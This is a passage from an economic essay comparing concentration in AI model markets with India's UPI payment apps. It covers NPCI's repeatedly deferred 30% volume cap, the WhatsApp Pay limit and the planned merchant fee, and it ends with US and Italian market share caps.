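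A monopoly could be careless too. In the race model, a lone team chooses perfect safety because, with no rivals, it loses nothing by taking precautions. A real company would still save money by testing less, and outsiders would have no comparable AI model to judge its work against.

Limited evidence suggests that competition affects safety. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. The revision shows that a leading developer was planning for competitive pressure, but not that the pressure had made any product less safe. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI released an update within a week of losing first place in a public ranking to Google DeepMind. This is evidence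 that OpenAI hurried, but not that it skipped tests.

Other industries offer more direct evidence. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett and colleagues, found that New York State garages facing more local competition were more likely to pass cars on emissions tests. Drivers wanted to pass, and the pollution mostly harmed other people. AI customers often want a reliable product, so the comparison is closest for risks to outsiders, such as a model helping someone carry out a cyberattack.

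The case against concentrated control relies more on political history and reasoning about future systems, because no AI developer has tried to seize power. But there is some evidence that internal checks on developers can fail. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. The episode suggests that a board's formal power may be of little use against an executive whom investors and employees support, though it does not show that Altman misused his position.

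This evidence does not show how many developers would be safest. A common safety standard would reduce the risk from racing without requiring a regulator to choose a number. In the race model, if every team had to choose a safety level of at least 0.8, the risk of disaster could not exceed 20%, whether there were two teams or ten. In practice, a regulator would have to find a way to measure safety and inspect every developer capable of causing serious harm, which would be easier with fewer developers.

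## Whether AI models concentrate for the same reasons as payment apps

The right tool depends on why a few firms lead. Requiring firms to interoperate helps if customers find it hard to leave, while public infrastructure helps if rivals can't afford to enter. The leading UPI apps spent heavily to win customers in a market where payments earn an app almost nothing. AI developers can charge their customers, but they need far more money for research, and they depend on computing power that a few companies control.

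### How large the leaders are

ChatGPT is further ahead of other chatbots than PhonePe is of other payment apps. It had more than 81% of the 76 billion sessions on six chatbots in September 2026, and no rival reached 10%, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). That share alone adds over 6,500 points to the chatbots' HHI, while PhonePe and Google Pay together add about 3,050 to UPI's. The estimate counts visits to websites and apps, so someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day counts ten times. It also leaves out Microsoft's and Meta's assistants.

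Other measures give very different results. Loupia (2026), in *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA*, reported that ChatGPT sent 95% of the visitors who reached websites from an AI assistant in August, though an assistant that shows more links will send more visitors. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, put ChatGPT's market share below 50% in June. ChatGPT's share can hardly have risen from under 50% to over 81% in three months, so the two figures must measure different things.

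OpenAI's lead is much less secure among businesses. In April 2026, Anthropic passed it in number of business customers for the first time, according to data from the corporate card company Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Surveys of companies disagree about who leads, partly because they measure different things. The investment firm Menlo Ventures found that Anthropic had 32% of use in mid-2025 and OpenAI had 25%, as heise online's *Changing of the guard* reports. In a later survey that measured spending, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, OpenAI had about 56%.

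Menlo's survey ranked Anthropic first, while the survey by a16z (the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz) ranked OpenAI first, and each firm has invested in the company its survey ranked first. Menlo's sample also included AI start-ups, while a16z asked 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Those executives expected OpenAI to take 53% of spending in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18% each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Those shares would give an HHI of about 3,500, similar to UPI's.

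Revenue is also growing too fast for last year's market shares to be a good guide. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*) and $16.8 billion in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). By the end of October, its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). Anthropic and OpenAI together take 89% of the revenue of AI start-ups, according to The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. But that figure leaves out Google and other established companies, which are among their strongest competitors.

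### What the OECD's figures measure

The most encouraging evidence about competition comes from the OECD's June 2026 brief. The OECD counted 47 language model developers in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and 453 active models, up from 22. Over the past three years, the number of developers at what it calls the "AI Economic Frontier" rose from two to eight.

The frontier consists of the models that offer the best quality for their price. The OECD scores each model's quality with a weighted index of common benchmarks, and uses the price per token that customers pay to reach the model through the cloud. A model is on the frontier if no other model is at least as good for less money. The four models in this example are invented:

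| Model | Quality score | Price per million tokens | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | $0.20 | Yes |
| B | 60 | $2 | Yes |
| C | 55 | $3 | No, because B is better and cheaper |
| D | 70 | $15 | Yes |

If a different company developed each model, three developers are on the frontier, even if C has 90% of the customers and A has none. The OECD's count therefore measures how many companies can make a competitive offer, which is closer to contestability than to market share.

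Customers don't necessarily switch to cheaper models when they are available. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied prices and use on the model marketplace OpenRouter. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark score, but accounted for only about 25% of use in December 2025. Customers may value reliability or privacy, which benchmarks don't measure, or they may trust a familiar company.

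The OECD's price index, which fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, also adjusts for quality, so a better model at the old price counts as a price cut. Closed developers usually cut prices this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, cost nearly the same at launch. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models, weighted by use, changed price in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. Some open-weight models are available from more than 20 companies, which have to compete on price. Closed developers are under more pressure to improve their models than to discount them.

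Most of the new developers publish open-weight models. The number of developers on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025, but only ten sold closed models, and that number had not changed since April. The OECD's count of 47 developers therefore overstates the number of challengers to OpenAI. The OECD calls the market "highly oligopolistic", although it also finds that developers stay on the frontier for only a few months.

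Fast turnover could be temporary. Frost and colleagues cite research by Beraja and Buera on innovative industries, in which companies first compete intensely to win the market. Many then leave, and the industry becomes more concentrated. The presence of eight developers on the frontier in 2026 is as consistent with that pattern as with lasting competition.

### Comparing the causes

The two markets share some causes of concentration, but the strongest ones differ.

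| Cause | Payment apps on UPI | AI | AI layer most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network effects | Weak, because all apps share a network | Weak so far | Applications |
| Fixed costs | Mostly the cost of winning customers | Very high for the newest models | Chips, cloud and models |
| Data feedback | Little effect on the payment itself | Plausible, with mixed evidence | Models |
| Switching costs | Low for anyone with a second app | Low by contract, higher in practice | Applications |
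| Defaults | Saved addresses and contact lists | Stronger in business software | Applications |
| Zero prices | Newcomers earn almost nothing | Mainly affect consumer chatbots | Applications |
| Control of inputs | NPCI, a non-profit | A few companies, some of them competitors | Chips and cloud |

The OECD lists network effects as a cause of concentration in AI applications but not in foundation models. It warns that open software and common standards could still favour a few companies if many other products come to rely on those companies' software or standards.

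Fixed costs are far higher in AI. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026. About every five weeks, it spent as much as PhonePe says it invested in UPI over a decade.

Answering customers' requests cost Anthropic only $2.4 billion in the same six months. For each dollar of revenue, it spent about 60 cents on computing for research and 15 cents on serving customers. A rival with a tenth of Anthropic's sales would have to spend about $6 per dollar of revenue to match its research computing budget. The natural monopoly argument rests on this pressure, and a small payment app faces nothing comparable.

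Some newcomers enter the market at much lower cost. DeepSeek, then an almost unknown Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025. André, Bétin and colleagues (2025), in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, placed R1 at the very top of AI capabilities, although it cost a fraction as much to develop as other leading models. DeepSeek also charged about a tenth as much for access. High fixed costs protect the newest models from competition much better than older ones. The price of a model as good as the original GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, according to Demirer and colleagues.

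Data could give AI leaders an advantage that payment apps lack. PhonePe can use payment records to sell loans, but those records don't make a user's next payment any better. An AI developer can train its next model on what people asked the last one. So far this advantage has not been decisive. OpenAI has far more conversations to train on than Anthropic, but still fell behind it in business customers. On OpenRouter, xAI took first place in 2025 after releasing a popular coding model, even though Anthropic and Google had handled most of the use until then.

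Developers that use their models to build better models may gain a more lasting lead. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told investors that this is its core plan and that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Sharing user data with competitors would do little to reduce this lead, because the lead comes from having the best model and enough computing power to use it.

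### How easily customers leave

Anthropic's customers are contractually almost as free to leave as PhonePe's. Kahn reports that many contracts let them cut their use or cancel with little or no notice. In June 2026 customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, which is less than two months of sales at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. The company now offers discounts to customers who agree to spend a minimum amount over several years. If most accept, contracts will lock them in even where the technology does not.

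PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that the technology also creates lock-in. Companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into their compliance procedures and their systems for testing and releasing software. A rival might match Claude on benchmarks within a year, but Anthropic's customers would still have to redo that work to switch. The argument is plausible for large companies, but the paper analyzes Anthropic's value to investors and does not measure how many customers leave.

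There is less evidence about what customers actually do. Demirer and colleagues examined companies that bought models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But most companies that used several models gave over 90% of their use to one, which suggests they were only trying out the others. OpenAI's models were also the only ones widely used on Azure at the time, so a company using two models may have been using an old and a new one from OpenAI. The figures therefore show little about how readily companies switch developers.

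OpenRouter offers a better test because its customers reach every model through the same interface, which removes most of the technical work of switching. The leading company there changed often. Anthropic peaked at 50% of use in early 2025, Google reached just over 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI then overtook both. None of the ten most popular models in December had existed in February.

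But the leading developer still had between 25% and 50% of use throughout the year. Easy switching had more effect on which company led than on the leader's share. Use was more concentrated within individual tasks than overall, with an HHI of 3,000 to 5,000 in programming and close to 8,000 in translation. This may be partly because different developers' models suit different work. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet model took customers mainly from older versions of Sonnet and hardly affected other companies' models.

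OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. It handles just under 1% of all language model use, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), and many of its customers are start-ups, which probably switch models more readily than a bank would. But larger customers also seem to respond to quality. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, slow by its standards, and Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when its models had lost ground to rivals'.

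### Defaults and free products

A company that already reaches customers through another product can put its AI in front of them. Google has done this with Gemini and says the app has a billion monthly users. But Gemini sent fewer than 3% of the visitors that websites received from AI assistants in August, Loupia reports, and had under 10% of chatbot sessions in September. Its placement has done more to get people to try Gemini than to get them to rely on it. The visitor and session figures probably leave out people who use Gemini inside Google's search engine or email, so they may understate the benefit of that placement.

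Defaults may matter more at work. The Decoder reports that Microsoft dominates AI applications at large companies, even though OpenAI leads in spending on models. Microsoft can add an assistant to office software that employees already use, and the employer doesn't have to approve a new supplier.

Many people use chatbots for free, as they do UPI apps. In both markets, that favours companies with enough money to wait for another source of income.

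Business customers pay for AI, which gives newcomers a chance to compete on price that small payment apps don't have. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from companies that pay according to how much they use, so they have good reason to look for something cheaper. A consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month.

### Who controls chips and cloud

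Customers can leave AI developers much more easily than developers can leave their suppliers. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing and must pay for much of it even if its customers use little. At least $389.9 billion, or about four-fifths, will go to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. By November, Anthropic's total purchase and lease commitments had reached $900.9 billion, about half of which is due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes.

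Chips and cloud are also more concentrated than models. In 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for GPUs, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market, according to figures from Gambacorta and Shreeti that the OECD cites. Nvidia's share alone gives an HHI above 8,000. Those shares are three years old, but recent spending suggests newcomers will struggle to catch up. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026.

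The same companies are investing in developers. Frost and colleagues found that the listed American AI giants accounted for nearly 70% of investment deals in AI models between 2020 and 2024, and about a third of those in applications and infrastructure. One company can therefore be a developer's supplier, shareholder and competitor at once. Amazon, for instance, has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, sells it computing power and develops its own models.

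Anthropic has some protection against its business partners. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". The company also buys from at least six cloud suppliers, which makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms. A small developer with a single cloud contract has no such protection. Even without votes, a supplier can raise its prices or serve its own models first when chips run short.

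A leading model can also become a scarce input. Anthropic initially released its Mythos models only to selected companies because of cybersecurity risks. The OECD warns that such arrangements could give those companies an unfair advantage over those that have to wait. NPCI also controls an essential input, UPI, but its purpose is to connect competing apps, and it doesn't give a few of them a better version.

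### Which layer each tool would have to reach

A share cap would fit consumer chatbots better than models. ChatGPT has led other chatbots since its launch in 2022, and its share of sessions is far above any limit like India's. Among business users, a cap would often apply to a company that was about to lose its lead anyway. A 30% limit on OpenRouter would have applied to Anthropic in early 2025 and to Google a few months later, but both soon lost first place without a cap.

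A cap on model use could also strengthen the companies that own the data centres. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its computing commitments. If a regulator stopped Anthropic from taking new customers, it would still owe its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars. Alphabet could use its spare chips for search or rent them to others, so the same restriction would hurt it less. A regulator worried about who controls chips and cloud computing would have to act on them directly.

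Interoperability would have to extend to the applications where customers' work builds up, such as programming tools and assistants that remember past conversations. A common interface for models would help, but it would not move a company's testing systems or compliance procedures to a rival. At the cloud layer, contracts are a bigger obstacle than technology. Even if Anthropic could move its models to another cloud overnight, it would still have to pay the old one, so a regulator would have to limit the length of these contracts.

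Public infrastructure would have to include computing power, which accounts for most of the fixed cost. But a public data centre full of Nvidia chips would help model developers without reducing Nvidia's share of the chip market, and might increase it. A government that also wanted more competition in chips would have to buy some from Nvidia's rivals, even if those chips were harder to use at first.

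Governments could also limit what a dominant AI supplier charges. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a monopolist that charges one fee for access to its AI and another for each use. The access fee keeps some businesses out of the market, and the usage fee raises costs for those that enter. If a government caps only one, the monopolist recovers the money through the other, so a price limit would have to cover both.

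## What happened to India's cap, 2020 to 2026

UPI should be an easier place to enforce a market share cap than any layer of AI, because NPCI can measure each app's share and stop an app from adding users. But NPCI has never applied the 30% limit to PhonePe or Google Pay in the six years since announcing it.

### The moving deadline

NPCI first gave apps already above the cap until the end of 2022 to comply. Four weeks before that deadline, it gave them two more years. On 31 December 2024, the last day of that extension, it gave them another two years.

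| NPCI's decision | Deadline | Stated reason | PhonePe and Google Pay's joint share around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2020 | End of 2022 | To address risks as UPI grows | 80.0% (May 2021) |
| 2 December 2022 | End of 2024 | UPI's usage and potential, and the need for more users | 81.5% (July 2022) |
| 31 December 2024 | End of 2026 | "Various factors" | 85.1% (October 2024) |

The 2024 decision was NPCI's second extension of the deadline, but PTI's *NPCI extends market cap deadline for UPI apps for another two years* (2025) called it the third, and Electronic Payments International repeated the number. The higher count probably includes the original grace period.

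When NPCI delayed the cap in 2022, it wrote that digital payments needed "multi-fold penetration". This helps explain the delay, because a freeze would have closed the two most popular apps to new users just when NPCI wanted many more people to join. NPCI explained the second delay less fully. *NPCI extends UPI volume cap compliance deadline* (Kayastha, 2025) quotes a circular that refers only to "various factors", while Outlook Business attributes the delay to operational challenges.

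NPCI's 2021 procedure allows a partial limit on one app's sign-ups, so NPCI had an option between a full freeze and postponement. A trial on Google Pay alone would have shown whether the people turned away joined other apps or gave up on UPI. NPCI postponed the rule for everyone instead, so nobody knows which they would have done.

By 30 November 2026, NPCI had not decided what to do about the latest deadline. People aware of the matter told Business Standard that NPCI would probably defer the cap again, by less than two years, and was unlikely to abandon it. Raising the limit to 40% might not settle the dispute, because PhonePe would still have to give up about five percentage points of market share.

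Each postponement makes the next deadline less believable. Suppose PhonePe thinks there is a 90% chance of another deferral. If it cut its promotions in advance, it would certainly lose customers, and there is a 90% chance that the cut would be unnecessary. It does better to keep growing until NPCI acts. The delays also made the cap harder to enforce, since the leaders' joint share rose by about five points between 2021 and late 2024.

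### How the shares changed

The table below, like the cap, is based on the number of payments. It combines NPCI data from Entrackr, an Indian start-up news site, with figures from Business Standard's *PhonePe tops UPI in July with 8.93 bn transactions, 46% market share* and Outlook Money's *WhatsApp Pay UPI Value More Than Doubles From Last Year*.

| Month | PhonePe | Google Pay | Both | All other apps |
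|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 47.6% | 33.9% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| October 2024 | 47.7% | 37.4% | 85.1% | 14.9% |
| July 2025 | 45.9% | 35.6% | 81.4% | 18.6% |
| October 2025 | 45.5% | 34.6% | 80.1% | 19.9% |
| July 2026 | 45.9% | 32.3% | 78.2% | 21.8% |
| October 2026 | 45.1% | 31.9% | 77.0% | 23.0% |

Between October 2024 and October 2026, PhonePe and Google Pay's combined contribution to UPI's HHI fell from about 3,670 points to 3,050. PhonePe's market share fell by 2.6 percentage points, almost all of it in the first year. In the year to July 2026, PhonePe's payments grew by 21.6%, the same rate as the whole market, while Google Pay's grew by only 10.5%. If Google Pay keeps losing share at its recent pace, it will drop below 30% around the middle of 2027. A short deferral of the cap could therefore leave PhonePe as the only app above the 30% limit.

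Measuring from October 2024 exaggerates the leaders' long-term decline, because their joint share had peaked a few months earlier. According to NiftyTrader, it was 80.0% in May 2021, 86.0% in May 2024 and 79.0% in May 2026, a net fall of one percentage point over five years.

Trouble at Paytm, the third-largest app, contributed a lot to the peak. Early in 2024, India's central bank came close to shutting down Paytm's banking unit, according to StartupTalky's *PhonePe and Google Pay Are Losing Ground to Newcomers*. Paytm's share fell from 13.1% in May 2023 to 8.1% a year later, while the leaders gained 3.4 points. Newer apps then cut the leaders' share back to roughly where it had started.

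Apps outside the top three have still grown, from about 5% of payments in July 2022 to about 14% in July 2026. Paytm lost around five percentage points over those four years, more than PhonePe and Google Pay combined. UPI now depends less on the top three apps, but nearly as much as before on PhonePe and Google Pay.

The leaders look slightly stronger by value than by number of payments. In October 2025 they had 80.1% of payments by number and 82.9% by value, based on Entrackr's figures. In August 2026 they still had about 80% by value, according to a Reuters report in VCCircle, *India postpones UPI payment fee rollout until after Diwali* (2026). Navi, one of the fastest-growing newcomers, had 2.5% of payments in August 2025 but only about 1% of their value, so it is a much smaller challenger than its share under the cap suggests.

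### Why the leaders lost ground

Two new apps account for most of the fall since 2024. Navi, backed by the Flipkart co-founder Sachin Bansal, and Flipkart's own super.money together had 5.5% of payments by May 2026, about two years after they launched, Outlook Business reports. BHIM, NPCI's own app, grew fivefold to 1%. The three apps' gains add up to more than six of the seven percentage points that PhonePe and Google Pay lost between May 2024 and May 2026. The figures do not show which app each customer left, so this is only an accounting match.

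Financial incentives probably explain much of the change. Entrackr's *August marks all-time high UPI transactions for PhonePe and Google Pay* suggests discounts and promotions as a cause. Several newer apps also let customers pay through UPI with a RuPay credit card, and attract them with cashback, rewards and interest-free periods. Unlike ordinary UPI payments, credit card payments generally carry a merchant fee, which can help pay for the rewards.

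NPCI helped the challengers too. It approved 20 new payment app providers in 2024 and relaxed its rules on feature parity, which require apps to support the same UPI functions. A start-up can now launch with fewer features and have its engineers focus on the ones its customers want. NPCI also plans to let smaller apps offer some features early or exclusively. These measures may have mattered, but Navi and super.money had far more financial backing than a typical start-up.

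Part of the shift also stayed within one corporate group. Walmart controls both PhonePe and Flipkart, so a customer who moves from PhonePe to super.money reduces the leading app's share without leaving Walmart. NPCI's cap counts the two apps as separate competitors. That is reasonable if the concern is outages and the apps run on separate systems, but it understates the concentration of private power.

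The threat of the cap seems a weaker explanation. PhonePe and Google Pay faced the same threat between 2021 and 2024, when their joint share rose. If PhonePe had been shrinking to comply, its share should have fallen fastest as the 2026 deadline approached, but it hardly moved. Google Pay had a better reason to hold back because it was close enough to the limit to comply, but no evidence has emerged that it held back. The rule may have worked indirectly by persuading investors that smaller apps would eventually get the sign-ups the leaders lost. The share data are not enough to confirm this or rule it out.

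Paytm's experience is a rough test of a freeze on new users. It could not sign up new UPI users for much of 2024, until NPCI allowed it to that autumn, according to Entrackr's *PhonePe, G-Pay lead UPI market share*. Paytm's share had stopped falling by the summer, at about 8%, with the ban still in force, so the earlier drop probably came mostly from existing customers leaving over the trouble at its bank. A few months is too short to measure a freeze's slow effect, but a large app with happy customers would have lost even less in that time.

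### The limit NPCI did enforce

For years, NPCI strictly limited how many payment users WhatsApp, a challenger, could have. WhatsApp began testing payments in 2018 with one million users, according to PYMNTS's *Facebook’s WhatsApp to Expand Indian Payments Service After NPCI Approval*. NPCI (2020) approved WhatsApp's full launch on the day it announced the volume cap, but allowed WhatsApp no more than 20 million payment users.

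At the time, WhatsApp looked more likely to dominate UPI than either of today's leaders. It had 400 million users in India, while Google Pay had 75 million and PhonePe had 60 million, The Wire reported. Indian fintech companies had warned that WhatsApp could use its messaging audience to become a payments giant very quickly, according to Outlook Business' *WhatsApp Pay Sees Muted 17% Rise in UPI Volumes Post Cap Removal*.

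NPCI raised the limit in steps:

| Date | Most users WhatsApp could sign up for payments |
|---|---|
| November 2020 | 20 million |
| November 2021 | 40 million |
| April 2022 | 100 million |
| 31 December 2024 | No limit |

NPCI raised WhatsApp Pay's user limit to 100 million (NPCI, 2022) and later removed it (NPCI, *WhatsApp Pay Can Now Extend UPI Services To All Users in India*, 2024). It deferred the volume cap for the second time on the same day it decided to remove the limit (Upadhyay, *NPCI lifts limit for WhatsApp Pay, extends UPI cap by 2 years*).

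NPCI could easily enforce the limit on WhatsApp because the service needed its approval to launch, and few people would miss a service they had never had. The limit also didn't slow the spread of digital payments, because PhonePe and Google Pay were signing up plenty of new users. If NPCI had stopped those two leaders from adding users, almost all new users would have had to join through other apps, which together started only about 15% of payments in late 2024.

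A regulator that limits a firm before it grows has to guess which firm will become too large. NPCI restrained WhatsApp while the companies that came to dominate UPI kept adding users. Whatever its purpose, the limit protected those companies from their best-known potential challenger.

It is much less clear that WhatsApp would have succeeded without the limit. In the six months before April 2022, it was allowed up to 40 million payment users but handled only about 2.6 million payments a month, according to Choudhury's *WhatsApp to bet big on payments in India after NPCI nod*. That is about one monthly payment for every 15 users allowed. Later that year, WhatsApp offered selected users up to ₹105 in cashback, but it still handled only 6.2 million payments in July.

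WhatsApp's growth remained modest after the limit ended. Its monthly payments rose by 17% between December 2024 and June 2025, from 57.9 million to 67.5 million, while UPI as a whole grew by about 10%. WhatsApp's share stayed under 0.4%. Its payments then grew faster, reaching 167.9 million in July 2026, but that was only 0.7% of the UPI total and put WhatsApp eighth among UPI apps.

Mihir Gandhi, a payments specialist at the consultancy PwC India, told Outlook Business that many payments on WhatsApp failed and that users often found the person they wanted to pay had not registered for its payment service. The limit would have made the second problem worse. If only one in eight of Alice's contacts can receive money through WhatsApp, she has reason to open PhonePe instead, and she may not come back once she is used to it. WhatsApp also entered the market late and did little marketing.

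Navi and super.money arrived even later than WhatsApp and lacked its audience, yet together they attracted several times as many payments. This suggests that a large audience was not enough, and that by the end WhatsApp's own choices held it back at least as much as NPCI did. NPCI's limit may have done more damage in 2020 and 2021, when the leaders were building their user bases, but there is no way to test this.

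### Free payments and the new entrants

India's merchants have paid no fee on ordinary UPI payments for more than six years. This helped UPI spread, because a street vendor with a printed code could accept digital payments without giving up any income.

The lack of a fee made it hard for new apps to earn a living, as NPCI's chief executive pointed out, but some companies still entered. It favoured those that could use a payment app to sell something else. Navi lends money, Flipkart runs an online shop, and WhatsApp's owner, Meta, sells advertising. The companies NPCI approved in 2024 ranged from start-ups to large financial firms that offer loans, credit cards or share trading. A company that offered only a better payment app had no obvious way to survive, even if the app was popular.

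### The merchant fee and its postponement

The government long rejected any charge on UPI payments but changed course after a parliamentary committee took up the issue (Mondal, *The art and science behind UPI transaction fee*, 2026). Parliament had cleared the way for a fee by August 2026. On 15 September, the committee that oversees UPI's development set the merchant fee at 0.4% on payments above ₹2,000, with a maximum of ₹300 (Business Standard, *Next phase for UPI*, 2026).

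A shop that sells a ₹20,000 refrigerator would pay a fee of ₹80, and one that sells ₹1,500 of groceries would pay nothing. The fee reaches its maximum of ₹300 at ₹75,000, so a jeweller would pay the same on a ₹75,000 necklace as on one that cost twice as much. Transfers between people and smaller merchant payments remain free, according to Hindustan Times' *UPI volumes will largely remain intact despite new MDR rollout* (2026).

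The fee was due to begin on 15 October. Retailers and a large broker objected, and on 13 October NPCI postponed it until after Diwali, the Hindu festival on 8 November. NPCI cited the festive season, when Indians buy many of the expensive goods the fee would cover. Business Standard's *Festival breather* (2026) had reported that the new date might be 1 January 2027 and that the government might extend the exemption for small businesses to those with annual sales of up to ₹4 million. The fee had not taken effect by the end of November.

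The postponement matters for the volume cap because officials had hoped to introduce the fee before enforcing it. They expected smaller apps to spend the fee income on winning customers. If NPCI froze PhonePe's sign-ups before the fee was in place, it would send millions of people to companies that lose money serving them. Some might cut back on fraud checks or customer support, or leave the market. A person with knowledge of the discussions told Business Standard that the decision would have been easier if the fee had already been in place.

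This link makes economic sense but weakens the rule. Retailers who object to a 0.4% charge can now delay a limit on PhonePe, even though they have no particular interest in how many payment apps India has. NPCI would have to persuade shops to accept the fee, wait for smaller apps to earn and spend the money, and then decide whether they had grown enough for a freeze. Someone could reasonably ask for more time at each stage.

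### Who would collect the money

Most of the fee would go to PhonePe and Google Pay, the companies that NPCI wants to limit. An estimate reported by Reuters puts their income from it at about $900 million a year out of $1.1 billion, or 82%, which is close to their share of UPI payments by value.

The other apps would share about $200 million a year in fees. PhonePe spent about $7 to win each customer. At that rate, $200 million could bring in about 29 million customers a year, and the leaders' $900 million could bring in about 129 million. Smaller apps would have more to spend, but the leaders would still have more than four times as much fee income.

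The fee could still make entry more attractive. A total of $1.1 billion a year is about $2.20 for each of UPI's 500 million users. A newcomer that spent $7 to win an average customer would recover the money in a little over three years, whereas today it can recover it only by selling that customer something else. Investors might finance a company on those terms even though PhonePe would earn more in total. The leaders would also have more to lose, because each customer who left would reduce their fee income.

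But a newcomer may struggle to attract average customers. The average UPI payment in the first half of 2026 was ₹1,297, well below the ₹2,000 threshold, according to IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026). Business Today's *The Rs 606 problem* (2026) concludes from NPCI data that the fee would apply to almost nothing Indians buy. Apps that grew through small purchases would gain the least. Navi and CRED handled nearly the same number of payments in October 2024, but Navi's averaged about ₹560 and CRED's about ₹3,600. Only part of CRED's total would count towards the fee, but CRED would probably earn far more than Navi.

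NPCI could divide the fee income differently. Malik (2026) reports in *UPI fee* that NPCI already says this income will stay within the UPI system and pay for things such as infrastructure, security and customer service. Singh (2026) proposes in *UPI-MDR* that each app's portion be linked to its market share in a way that favours smaller and Indian-owned apps.

For example, if no app could collect more than 30% of the total, PhonePe and Google Pay would receive at most $660 million between them, and the other apps would get $440 million instead of $200 million. PhonePe could keep all its customers and sign up new ones. It would earn less per payment than a smaller rival and would surely object that this penalized success, but NPCI could enforce the limit by withholding money instead of turning away users.

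## Market share caps in television, banking and energy

Other countries have also had trouble with market share caps. The United States has limited the size of cable companies, television station owners and banks. Italy limited its former energy monopolies, and China drafted share thresholds for payment companies. Some of these limits did constrain large firms, mostly by blocking a purchase or forcing a sale. India's NPCI has the harder job of limiting companies that grow by signing up users themselves.

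| Limit | What counts | What it restricts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cable companies, 30%, 1993 to 2009 | Pay-TV subscribers | Mainly acquisitions | A court rejected it twice |
| US television station owners, 39%, since 2004 | Households in the owner's markets | New licences and acquisitions | The regulator voted to repeal it in 2026 |
| US banks, 10%, since 1994 | Deposits and, since 2010, liabilities | Acquisitions | Still in force, but two banks have grown past it |
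| Italian electricity, 50%, from 2003 | Power generated or imported | Total size | Enel sold power stations |
| Italian gas, 75% falling to 61%, 2002 to 2010 | Gas put into the national network | Total size | Eni sold gas to rivals outside Italy |
| Chinese payment firms, several thresholds, 2021 draft | Share of payments | Nothing automatically | The final rules left them out |

### Why a court rejected the cable cap

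In 1992 the US Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to limit how many subscribers one cable company could serve. Congress worried that a very large company could kill a new channel by refusing to carry it. The FCC set the limit at 30% in 1993 but suspended it because a district court had found the law unconstitutional. The suspension lasted until an appeals court upheld the law in May 2000.

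By then the FCC had rewritten the rule to spare most companies that grew by competing. The new rule calculated a company's share by dividing its subscribers by all pay-TV subscribers, including satellite customers. But the company's total excluded subscribers it gained by laying cable in a rival's territory and those in areas where it won a franchise after October 1999. The rule's "main bite" was therefore on mergers, the D.C. Circuit said in *Time Warner Entertainment Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2001). NPCI made the opposite choice, since a sign-up freeze affects only customers an app wins for itself.

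The cap affected AT&T most. Billek (2000) reports that the FCC let it buy a rival, MediaOne, within days of the May 2000 ruling. Counting a stake in Time Warner's cable business, AT&T then had an interest in 34 million subscribers, or 40% of the market, according to Next TV's *Supremes Stamp Out MSO-Size Appeal*. It faced having to sell some of that interest until the D.C. Circuit ruled against the cap in March 2001.

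The case turned on how the FCC had arrived at 30%. It started from the share of the market that a new channel needs to have open to it:

open field = subscribers needed to survive ÷ (all subscribers × share reached)

The last term is the fraction of a cable company's customers who receive a channel once the company agrees to carry it. In 1999 the FCC estimated that a channel needed 15 million of 80 million subscribers and would reach half of those available to it. After rounding, this gave an open field of 40%, so a single company could serve 60% of the market without being able to put a channel out of business by refusing to carry it. The FCC halved this to 30% in case the two largest companies both refused.

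The D.C. Circuit found no evidence that cable companies were colluding against channels, and held that the law did not allow the FCC to protect a channel from two companies that independently decided not to carry it. The court concluded that the FCC's figures could justify a limit of 60% but not 30%.

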